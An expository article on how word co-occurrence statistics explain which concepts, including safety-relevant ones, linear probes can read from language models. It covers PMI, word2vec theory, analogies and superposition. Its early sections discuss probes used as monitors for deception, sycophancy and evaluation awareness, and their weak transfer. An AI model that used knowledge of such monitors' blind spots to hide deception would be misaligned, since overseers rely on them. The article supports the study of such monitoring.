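# Which corpus statistics make alignment-relevant concepts linearly decodable

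## What it means to read a concept off a model with a linear probe

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to estimate whether a concept is present, such as whether the text is toxic or whether a statement in it is false. Linear probes work for many concepts and fail for others, and there is no settled explanation of why. Some explanations start from corpus statistics, which are measurements of the text the model was trained on, and in particular from counts of which words occur near which other words. If these explanations are right, we should be able to use the counts to predict which concepts a probe will find before training the probe.

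Probes interest safety researchers because they take little compute and use a model's internals instead of its answers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes their growing use as monitors for toxicity, truthfulness and deception, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probe designs for Google's models. The safety concepts with enough published results to check the explanations are toxicity, moral wrongness, emotion and pain, the truth of statements, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts), harmful requests and refusal, and evaluation awareness (internal signs that a model is being tested). Good labelled examples of lying or evaluation awareness are hard to collect, so forecasting from training text which concepts a probe can detect would help developers decide which probes to build. It would also help them identify high-scoring probes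 that are probably tracking vocabulary and will fail once the vocabulary changes. No study found so far counts the statistics for a list of such concepts and then tests the forecasts, so the evidence has to come from experiments run for other purposes.

### From training text to hidden states

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large collection of text. The model's only task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it should put a high probability on "Paris". A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Pretraining has no labels for honesty or harm, so a base model learned anything it represents about them because it helped predict the next token.

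A model processes text in layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four base models whose hidden states contain between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A token's hidden state depends on context, so the hidden state at "bank" differs between "river bank" and "bank loan".

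At the last layer the model turns the hidden state into probabilities. Each word *y* in the vocabulary has its own output vector *u(y)*. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state *h* with every output vector (it multiplies matching entries and adds them up), and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, spell out a consequence. For any two candidate words,

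log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = *h* · ( *u*(queen) − *u*(king) ).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, which is what a linear probe computes. So a concept that consists of preferring one next word over another is linearly readable at the last layer by construction. This argument covers only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

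### Word counts and static embeddings

A static word embedding is older and simpler, and gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear in the same stretch of text, often a window of a few words on either side. In the lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a window of one word around "grape" picks up grammatical neighbours such as "fresh" and "juice", while a window of five picks up the topic.

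Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ].

Suppose that in a million windows one word appears in 200, another appears in 500, and both appear together in 5. If the words were independent, we would expect them to appear together in 1,000,000 × 0.0002 × 0.0005 = 0.1 windows. The observed count is 50 times that, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. (The lecture notes use base 2, which would give 5.6.) A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as they would if they were independent, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

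Word2vec's vectors are roughly a compressed table of PMI values, and they brought linear structure to wide attention. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. This regularity is less consistent than the example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) is a textbook with chapters on embeddings, transformers and pretraining for newcomers who want more detail.

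### Training and scoring a probe

Tsatsos's experiment follows the usual steps, starting from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". For each prompt, Tsatsos runs the model, picks a layer, averages the hidden states over the last eight tokens and stores the resulting vector *x* with the prompt's label. Tsatsos then fits a logistic regression, which chooses weights *w* and an offset *b* to make the score *w · x + b* high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones. This training adjusts only the probe and leaves the model fixed.

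A second recipe needs no fitting. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, set it beside logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state of the examples with the concept, subtracts the average of those without it, and scores a new example by its projection onto the difference:

*v* = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept), score = *v · x*.

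When the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the members of each pair share. "Concept direction" usually means the vector *v*. Logistic regression can detect the concept better because it can discount coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

Either kind of probe has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred examples, so its score on the training data means little. The score that matters is the one on examples held out from training. The common measure is the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tsatsos split the prompts by type, tested each time on a type absent from training, and got AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93.

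The AUC measures only ranking. Blocking prompts also requires a cut-off, and cut-offs transfer poorly between datasets. Tsatsos chose the cut-off that catches 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another public benchmark.

### Lexical baselines

A probe for toxicity may do no better than a list of swear words. To check, researchers can compare it with a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses the words of the text but no activations from the model's layers. The standard baseline uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to those that appear in many documents. In the version Singh teaches in *Natural Language Processing* (2024), a word's weight in a document is (1 + log₁₀ of its count there) × log₁₀ (number of documents / number of documents containing the word), so "the" gets almost no weight and a rare slur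 gets a lot. Another baseline averages the model's own input vectors for the words, before any layer has processed them; *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this alongside word and character counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a probe as evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline.

The margin between probes and word-based baselines varies a great deal. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identifies the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of texts, against 54.6% for TF-IDF and 54.5% for a probe on the input vectors, so the words alone account for most of the improvement over the 10% chance level. For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports TF-IDF only 0.01 to 0.08 AUC behind the probes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep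 Minds and Shallow Probes*, found that word counts detected attempts to jailbreak a chatbot (to talk it out of its safety rules) better than a probe transferred from another model, 0.98 against 0.93. For the sentiment of film reviews, the probe did better, 0.97 against 0.83, presumably because word counts miss negation in phrases like "not bad".

The probe's score and the baseline's score both depend on the test set. Tsatsos's best text-only classifier scored 0.73 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On the OR-Bench prompts, the probes led by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. Lee and Kondor built a toxicity test in which toxic and harmless texts use similar vocabulary. On that test, the baseline fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the probe from 0.95 to 0.85. The baseline also needs enough training examples. With 25 labelled texts instead of about 5,000, it scored only 0.67 on the ordinary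 toxicity test, which would have made a probe look far better by comparison.

A strong lexical baseline, such as a classifier that only counts words, usually weakens a probing paper's claims, but it is useful evidence when the question is about corpus statistics. If a concept changes which words people use, theories based on co-occurrence predict both that the model will have a direction for it and that a word counter will do well. High scores for both the probe and the word counter therefore fit these theories, but they leave open whether the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. Results are harder to explain when the word counter is near chance and the probe is not, because the individual words of the text can't account for them.

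### Decodable, general, used

A concept is linearly decodable if some linear probe predicts it on held-out examples. A stronger claim is that the concept has a single direction that also works on other kinds of data. A separate claim is that the model uses that direction to produce its answers. Discussions of probing often conflate these three claims.

The deception probes of Bajwa and Poesio show how far apart the first two can be. Their training pairs contain the same half-finished factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probes are applied only to the statement. On held-out pairs, three of the five probe variants reached an AUC of 1.000. On a second dataset, where the answers are identical and only the instructions differ, four of the five stayed above 0.95. On role-playing dialogues in which the deceptive answer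 itself differs from the honest one, the best variant reached 0.71. The probes had found something perfectly decodable, but it is doubtful that "deception" is the right name for it. A probe can also do well by memorising word identities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how researchers introduced control tasks that give words random labels for this reason. Such checks come up again with the predictions for safety concepts.

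Only an intervention can settle whether the model uses a direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's hidden states down into thousands of simpler components. They ranked the components separately by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The top entries of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing shared components changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for components that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for category membership in one of four models, Qwen3 14B. Probes often recovered the category reasonably well, but the directions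 had little effect on which words the model predicted.

Theories based on word counts try to explain how a representation forms. They help explain whether a concept can be decoded and, less directly, whether a direction generalises, but they cannot replace the intervention.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea behind linear probing is the linear representation hypothesis, which in its popular 2022 wording holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and they criticize how people use it. The hypothesis is false if it covers all features, because researchers have found circular and spiral representations, but if it covers only some features, no counterexample can refute it.

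They repair the hypothesis by making it local. For a given model, layer, precisely defined feature and distribution of test inputs, the question is whether any linear readout predicts the feature with an error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate and needs its own test. A small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the precise definition matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's were right up to 99% of the time.

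Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a further cut. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of feature vectors *a*ⱼ, each multiplied by the strength *z*ⱼ of that feature in the text. This is linear representation. A probe with weights *b*ᵢ then returns

*b*ᵢ · *x* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ ( *b*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ ),

which equals the strength of feature *i* only if the probe is nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all the other features. Otherwise they leak into the reading. Linear accessibility is the demand that the leakage stay small, and it has a price. To store *m* features of which at most *k* are active at once, a layer needs on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions if any method of decoding will do, but roughly *k*² log *m* if the decoding has to be linear. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is room for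 a great many readable concepts. There is no guarantee that a given concept is among them.

The weights of a good probe therefore also need not match the direction the concept adds to the hidden state. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering a change of units. If the scale of one coordinate doubles, the concept's displacement along it doubles, while the probe's weight on it must halve. The two directions also differ in practice. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception best on new data, but adding the difference of means to the hidden states did more to shift the model's judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive. They found the opposite pattern for sycophancy.

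None of these definitions explains why some features end up linear and others do not. Lee and colleagues call this an open problem. They mention co-occurrence in the pretraining text as one candidate explanation, but leave open whether it is the only factor and whether the link is causal.

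## How word co-occurrence produces directions in word embeddings

Researchers can calculate the learned vectors in a static embedding almost directly from word counts. Word2vec is a small network that only multiplies two tables of weights, and it ignores word order within its window, so its training loss depends on the text only through counts of words and pairs of words. Any direction in the trained vectors, such as the one from "man" to "woman", must therefore come from those counts. Researchers start with the table of numbers that the vectors are trained to reproduce, then work out which parts of it remain when the vectors are too short to reproduce all of it.

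### The table behind word2vec

Word2vec's usual training method is skip-gram with negative sampling. It gives each word two vectors, *w* for when the word stands at the centre of a window and *c* for when it appears as a neighbour. For every pair of words found together in the text, the program also makes up *k* false pairs by keeping the centre word and drawing a neighbour at random. The vectors have to tell real pairs from false ones, and the model's probability that a pair is real is

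σ(*w · c*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w · c*)).

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which inner product this training aims at. Take one pair and write *x* for its inner product *w · c*. Let *n* be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, and *r* the number of times we would expect it by chance, which is the count of the first word times the count of the second, divided by the total number of pairs. The random draws produce the same pair about *k r* times. The pair's contribution to the loss is then

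loss(*x*) = − *n* log σ(*x*) − *k r* log σ(−*x*).

The first term pushes *x* up and the second pushes it down. They balance where the derivative is zero:

− *n* σ(−*x*) + *k r* σ(*x*) = 0.

Since σ(*x*) / σ(−*x*) = exp(*x*), this gives exp(*x*) = *n* / (*k r*), and so

*x* = log(*n* / *r*) − log *k* = PMI − log *k*.

The pair from the earlier example had a PMI of 3.9. With five false pairs for every real one, training pushes the pair's inner product toward 3.9 − 1.6 = 2.3.

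The derivation assumes that *x* can be set independently for each pair, which requires more dimensions than the vectors in practice ever have. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion entries, while their longest vectors had 1,000 numbers each. At that length the trained loss was 6% to 7% away from its optimum, and with 100 numbers the gap was between 8% and 39%, depending on *k*. Pairs that never occur together are another problem, because their PMI is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match. The derivation therefore shows what word2vec is approximating, but not which approximation it learns.

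### Which patterns fit into a few hundred dimensions

Word2vec's vectors differ greatly from the best least-squares approximation of the PMI table with the same number of dimensions. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words, trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, and the least-squares approximation solved 8.4%. Words that rarely appear near each other have hugely negative PMI, and least squares uses most of its capacity to fit those values. Setting all negative values to zero raises its score only to 50.6%.

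Karkada and colleagues got much closer by approximating the loss instead of its solution. They replaced it with its Taylor expansion around zero, which is where training starts, and kept terms up to the square of the inner product. They also gave each word a single vector and weighted the pairs so that an error costs the same anywhere in the table. With these changes, the loss becomes the squared difference between the table of inner products and the table

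*M*\*(*i*, *j*) = [ P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) P(*j*) ] / ½ [ P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*) P(*j*) ].

Each entry of *M*\* is the observed co-occurrence probability minus the chance probability, divided by the average of the two. For pairs that are close to independent, the entry nearly equals PMI (they differ by about *M*\*³/12). They differ most at the extremes, because *M*\* always lies between −2 and 2. The pair with a PMI of 3.9 has an *M*\* of 1.9, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of minus infinity.

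A symmetric table like this one can be written as a sum of simple patterns, its eigenmodes. Each eigenmode μ assigns a number *v*μ(*i*) to every word *i* and has an eigenvalue λμ that measures how much of the table it accounts for:

*M*\*(*i*, *j*) = Σμ λμ *v*μ(*i*) *v*μ(*j*).

With *d* dimensions, the best available fit keeps the *d* eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues. The vector for word *i* is then

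*w*ᵢ = ( √λ₁ *v*₁(*i*), √λ₂ *v*₂(*i*), …, √λ_d *v*_d(*i*) ),

up to a rotation of the whole space, which leaves every inner product unchanged. Nothing on the right-hand side comes from training. Karkada and colleagues computed these vectors straight from the Wikipedia counts, which takes about ten minutes on an old consumer graphics card, and solved 66.3% of the analogies, almost as many as word2vec.

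If the vectors start out very small, training also learns the eigenmodes in order of eigenvalue, largest first. An eigenmode with eigenvalue λ stays near its starting size ε for a while, then grows quickly and reaches full strength after a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/ε). Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. On Wikipedia, the first three eigenmodes corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words with the highest values had no evident theme.

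The direction for a relation usually combines several eigenmodes. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of the leading eigenmodes carried most of the shared difference, and many of these related to history or change over time. Later eigenmodes mostly added differences specific to each pair. As dimensions increase, the shared part of the direction first becomes clearer and then becomes harder to distinguish from noise. Analogy scores can miss this decline because the vectors also spread out, so the correct answer can remain the nearest word even when the predicted point is further from it.

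The formula closely matches word2vec in both analogy scores and eigenmodes. But it weights all word pairs equally, which is an approximation. As Levy and Goldberg pointed out, word2vec's actual loss gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs, and no general formula exists for the solution of such a weighted problem.

### From attributes to parallelograms

For a real corpus, only a computer can find the eigenmodes of *M*\*. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, found them by hand for an idealised language. In their model each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or common, which we can write as +1 and −1. Every attribute influences co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of each attribute are equally common, sharing attribute *k* multiplies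 the chance of two words occurring together by 1 + *s*ₖ, and differing in it multiplies the chance by 1 − *s*ₖ:

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) × Πₖ (1 ± *s*ₖ).

The table of ratios P(*i*, *j*) / P(*i*) P(*j*) is then a Kronecker product, meaning that we can build the whole of it by multiplying together two-by-two tables, one for each attribute. Its eigenmodes are products of the eigenmodes of those small tables. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If αₖ(*i*) is the value of attribute *k* for word *i*,

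PMI(*i*, *j*) = constant + Σₖ γₖ αₖ(*i*) αₖ(*j*), with γₖ = ½ log [ (1 + *s*ₖ) / (1 − *s*ₖ) ].

This table has one eigenmode for each attribute and one for the constant. A word's vector is therefore its list of attributes, with each entry scaled by a fixed factor. Suppose "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, and so do "man" and "woman". Then king − queen and man − woman are the same vector, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly, for any strengths *s*ₖ.

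Without the logarithm, the table also has eigenmodes for combinations of attributes, such as being both feminine and royal, and these distort the parallelogram once the embedding has enough dimensions to include them. Korchinski and colleagues tested this using Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and a benchmark of 19,544 analogies. Vectors made from the logarithm did better than vectors made from the raw ratios. In simulations with eight attributes, the logarithm gave perfect accuracy as soon as the embedding had eight dimensions.

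The model also assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which is false but seems to do little harm. In a simulation with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the words, added noise to the remaining counts, and still got excellent analogies. The important condition is that there are many more words than attributes. The assumption that attributes are independent is harder to defend, since real attributes overlap and some make sense only for words that already have another. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", don't fit the model either.

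### Deleting the word pairs

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) concluded that regularities such as the gender direction do not come mainly from how often the paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", appear near each other. When they removed the co-occurrences of such pairs from the training text, the embeddings could still complete the analogies. Korchinski and colleagues similarly set the entries for the pairs in each type of analogy to zero in their Wikipedia table, and accuracy hardly fell.

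The attribute model explains this well. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table. Each word has exactly one partner that differs only in gender, so deleting all such pairs changes 256 entries, or 0.4% of the table. That can shift the eigenvalues by an amount of order √256 = 16, while the eigenvalues of the attributes are proportional to the vocabulary size, 256. The gap widens as the vocabulary grows. The gender difference between "king" and "queen" comes from their co-occurrence with all the other words, and their co-occurrence with each other is a tiny part of that.

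*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) extends the argument to continuous attributes such as the time of year, which produce circles and curves instead of parallelograms. These shapes, too, remain when the sentences that directly link the words are removed, because the underlying attribute affects many other words.

### Many weak markers or a few strong ones

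If a direction depends on the whole vocabulary, we should be able to estimate its strength from how many words a concept affects and by how much. A simple case needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose each text either has some property or lacks it, with equal probability. Write *z* = +1 or −1 for the two cases. The property changes the probability of *N* words, raising it for some (*a*ᵢ = +1) and lowering it for others (*a*ᵢ = −1):

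P(*i* | *z*) = P(*i*) (1 + *s* *a*ᵢ *z*).

So a word with *s* = 0.2 is 20% more common than average in texts of one kind and 20% less common in the other. Suppose also that, once we know *z*, the words occur independently. Averaging over the two kinds of text gives

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) × ½ [ (1 + *s* *a*ᵢ)(1 + *s* *a*ⱼ) + (1 − *s* *a*ᵢ)(1 − *s* *a*ⱼ) ] = P(*i*) P(*j*) (1 + *s*² *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ).

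The terms in *s* cancel and the term in *s*² remains. To leading order, then, the PMI is +*s*² for two words that the property shifts the same way and −*s*² for two words that it shifts in opposite ways. The affected part of the table is *s*² times the pattern *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ. It has a single eigenmode, with eigenvalue

λ = *N s*².

A thousand words with a tilt of 0.2 give an eigenvalue of 1,000 × 0.04 = 40, while twenty words with a tilt of 0.5 give 20 × 0.25 = 5. The property with many weak markers therefore takes priority over the one with a few strong markers, even though any single strong marker is far more informative. If both eigenmodes start at a size of 0.0001, the first reaches full strength nearly seven times sooner, according to Karkada and colleagues' formula for training time. When the words have different tilts, the sum of the squared tilts replaces *N s*². The attribute model is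 consistent with this, since its eigenvalue for an attribute is the number of words times γₖ, and its *s*ₖ corresponds to *s*² here.

Noise in the counts makes the difference larger still. Korchinski and colleagues use a standard result that independent errors with standard deviation *e* in a table for *V* words produce spurious eigenvalues of up to about 2*e*√*V*. For 10,000 words and a standard deviation of 0.1, that limit is about 20, so an eigenvalue of 40 can be distinguished from the noise but an eigenvalue of 5 cannot. Deleting word pairs also does more damage when there are few markers. If the twenty words are matched into ten pairs, deleting those pairs removes 5% of the entries that carry the property. Doing the same with the thousand words removes only 0.1%.

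An affected word's coordinate along the new direction is √λ times its entry in the eigenmode, or √(*N s*²) × *a*ᵢ/√*N* = *s* *a*ᵢ. The two groups of words are therefore 2*s* apart, regardless of the number of markers, *N*. However, *N* helps determine whether the embedding has the direction at all. Measuring only the distance between groups could therefore suggest that strong markers matter most, even though broad vocabularies matter most for which directions fit into a small embedding.

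This rough guide leaves out a good deal. It counts distinct words, so a rare marker contributes as much as a common one with the same tilt, whereas word2vec's loss gives frequent pairs more weight. It also ignores other properties that affect the same words. If two properties tilt much the same vocabulary, their eigenmodes mix, and neither direction corresponds to a single property.

### Earlier explanations of analogies

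Two earlier explanations start from the condition that a parallelogram must satisfy. Both reject the strong assumptions that an even earlier random-walk model of text makes about how word vectors spread through space.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, begin with lengths. If word2vec reproduces the PMI table exactly, and some further conditions hold, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as the following quantity rises:

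csPMI(*x*, *y*) = PMI(*x*, *y*) + log P(*x*, *y*).

The distance between two word vectors depends on the words' co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI). Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so an analogy requires "king" and "queen" to have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" to have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman". The four vectors must also lie in a plane. Across 14 types of analogy on Wikipedia, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Analogies between common countries and their capitals worked 95.4% of the time, and those between countries and currencies only 9.2%. The median capital pair occurs together about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, and the median currency pair 19 times.

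This seems to make the pair's own co-occurrence decisive, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion experiments. Deleting every co-occurrence of "king" and "queen" sends their csPMI to minus infinity, yet the analogy still holds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an exact fit that real embeddings don't have. But the theorem probably describes how a perfect parallelogram would appear in the counts, not what produces an approximate one. Analogies between countries and capitals may work well because each country and its capital also share many other neighbours, such as the names of politicians and local newspapers.

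A second result of Ethayarajh and colleagues fares better. They prove that, with an exact fit, an analogy holds precisely when

P(*w* | king) / P(*w* | queen) = P(*w* | man) / P(*w* | woman)

for every word *w* in the vocabulary. The inventors of GloVe had conjectured this in 2014. The proof is short, because the logarithm of each ratio is a difference of two PMI values, and hence a difference of two inner products. Since the condition involves every word, deleting a few pairs barely affects it. It holds by construction in Korchinski and colleagues' model, so we can read the attribute model as an explanation of where the equal ratios come from.

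Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together if it has the same neighbours as the two words have when they occur together. The argument rests on an identity, which Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes for two words *a* and *b* and a neighbour *c* as

PMI({*a*, *b*}, *c*) = PMI(*a*, *c*) + PMI(*b*, *c*) + error.

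The error is zero if *a* and *b* occur independently of each other, both in general and in the presence of *c*. If "king" is a good paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together and the error is small, the PMI values of "king" are roughly the sum of those of "man" and "royal", and the same is true of the vectors. "Man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen" because the same words are added to "man" to get "king" and to "woman" to get "queen". An advantage of this account is that it explains why an analogy can fail, which may be because the paraphrase is poor or because the words being paraphrased don't occur independently. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that it comes with no systematic evidence that real analogies work this way.

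Allen and Hospedales argued, against Ethayarajh and colleagues, that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The requirement that the four vectors lie in a plane now resolves this. They also criticised models that give each word a single vector, a design Karkada and colleagues later used, because the inner products of one set of vectors with itself cannot produce a table with negative eigenvalues, and the PMI table has some. This matters little in practice. In Karkada and colleagues' table for 10,000 words, 4,795 eigenvalues were zero or positive, and an embedding with 200 dimensions uses only the largest of them.

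The older accounts explain when words form a parallelogram in the full co-occurrence table, but assume that compression preserves it. They don't show which relations appear first or how many dimensions each one needs. The eigenvalues are more useful for predicting which concepts a small model will represent.

### Correlated words in shared dimensions

An embedding with 200 dimensions can't give each of 10,000 words its own dimension. Neural networks also store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The usual view is that the resulting overlap between features is unwanted, and that a good network should keep it small and filter it out. Garg and colleagues' requirement that leakage be small reflects this view.

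Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that leakage can help when features occur together. They took passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. They then trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses this list into *m* numbers and tries to restore it. If *f*ⱼ is 1 when word *j* is present and 0 otherwise, the restored value for word *i* is

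ReLU( |*w*ᵢ|² *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum in the middle is the leakage from other words. If the other words are unrelated to word *i*, the leakage is noise. If they tend to appear with it, the leakage is evidence that word *i* is present. The autoencoder exploits this by pointing related words in similar directions, so that "December" helps to restore "Christmas".

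The clearest case is "Beatles". When new passages contained "Beatles" and its usual surrounding words, the autoencoder reconstructed the word fairly well, explaining more than half of its variance. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the score was close to zero. The surrounding words improved the result for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The autoencoder has hardly any separate representation of the word and relies on the words that occur with it.

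Prieto and colleagues found more of this sharing when compression was severe or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language models. Weight decay favors sharing because keeping 10,000 words separate takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while storing only the *m* strongest patterns of co-occurrence takes about *m*. With *m* = 200, words formed clear clusters by topic. The clusters weakened at *m* = 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The network learns the same kind of leading patterns as word2vec, but it has a non-linear output.

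Whether a linear readout was enough depended on word frequency. In one 800-dimensional autoencoder, the 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear recovery, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with the ReLU. These figures don't apply to language models, which are far more complex than an autoencoder on word lists, but they suggest that frequency matters alongside co-occurrence.

If a concept's direction overlaps with those of concepts that usually appear with it, a text full of those other concepts will raise a probe's reading even when the concept itself is absent. In the autoencoder, the ReLU and a negative offset *b*ᵢ remove many of these false positives. Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap stops matching the signal when words co-occur differently in new data than they did in training. A linear probe can reduce these errors only through its threshold, and thresholds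 transfer poorly.

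## From words to sentences and hidden states

A static embedding has one vector for each word, but a probe uses the hidden state of a whole text. Connecting the two requires knowing how the subject of a text affects its words and how to infer the subject from the words. The usual starting point is the random-walk model of text, whose assumptions are rejected in the older explanations of analogies. Its central formula is almost the same as the one in a language model's output layer.

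### A topic that drifts

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, represent what a text is about at any moment as a vector *c* of length one. Every word *i* has a fixed vector *v*ᵢ, and the probability that it comes next is

P(*i* | *c*) = exp(*v*ᵢ · *c*) / Z(*c*).

The normaliser Z(*c*) is the sum of exp(*v*ⱼ · *c*) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A word is more likely the closer its vector's direction is to that of *c*. After each word, *c* takes a small random step, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic.

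The derivation assumes that *c* moves in small steps and, over a long text, visits all directions equally often. It also assumes that the word vectors point evenly in all directions, although their lengths may differ. With tens of thousands of evenly spread words, Z(*c*) is almost the same wherever *c* points. Arora and colleagues prove that its relative variation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the vocabulary size, so we can treat Z(*c*) as a constant Z.

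Now take two adjacent words *i* and *j*. Since *c* barely moves between them, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, averaged over all topics:

P(*i*, *j*) ≈ (1/Z²) × average over *c* of exp( (*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ) · *c* ).

If *c* points in a random direction in *d* dimensions, its inner product with a fixed vector *x* roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance |*x*|²/*d*. For such a variable, the average of the exponential is exp(variance/2). This gives

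log P(*i*, *j*) ≈ |*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ|² / 2*d* − 2 log Z,

log P(*i*) ≈ |*v*ᵢ|² / 2*d* − log Z.

Subtracting the two single-word terms from the pair term cancels Z and the squared lengths, and only the cross term remains:

PMI(*i*, *j*) ≈ *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ / *d*.

Typical word vectors in this model have a length of about √*d*. Two vectors of that length at an angle of 60 degrees have an inner product of *d*/2, so their PMI is 0.5 and the words occur together about 1.6 times as often as they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg derived much the same formula for word2vec, but only for vectors with enough dimensions to fit every pair separately. The random-walk model gives the formula for vectors with fewer dimensions too, because it assumes that a few hundred topic dimensions generate the text.

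Arora and colleagues tested the model on 3 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 68,430. For 1,000 random directions of *c*, the normaliser mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. The formula for single words implies that frequent words have longer vectors, and the correlation between squared length and log frequency was 0.75. The formula for PMI fitted less well than the formula for joint probabilities, with an average error of 17% against 5%, because PMI is a small difference between larger numbers.

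Analogies usually work despite an error of 17%, even though the best answer is often only slightly better than the second best. Arora and colleagues explain this by noting that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has to satisfy one equation for every word in the vocabulary. With 300 dimensions, that is 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns, so most of the errors cancel, as they do in a regression with far more data points than coefficients. If the errors have no systematic relation to the word vectors, the relative error falls by a factor of √(*n*/*d*) for *n* words and *d* dimensions, or about 15 here. This explanation also fits the deletion experiments, in which relations survived without their own word pairs.

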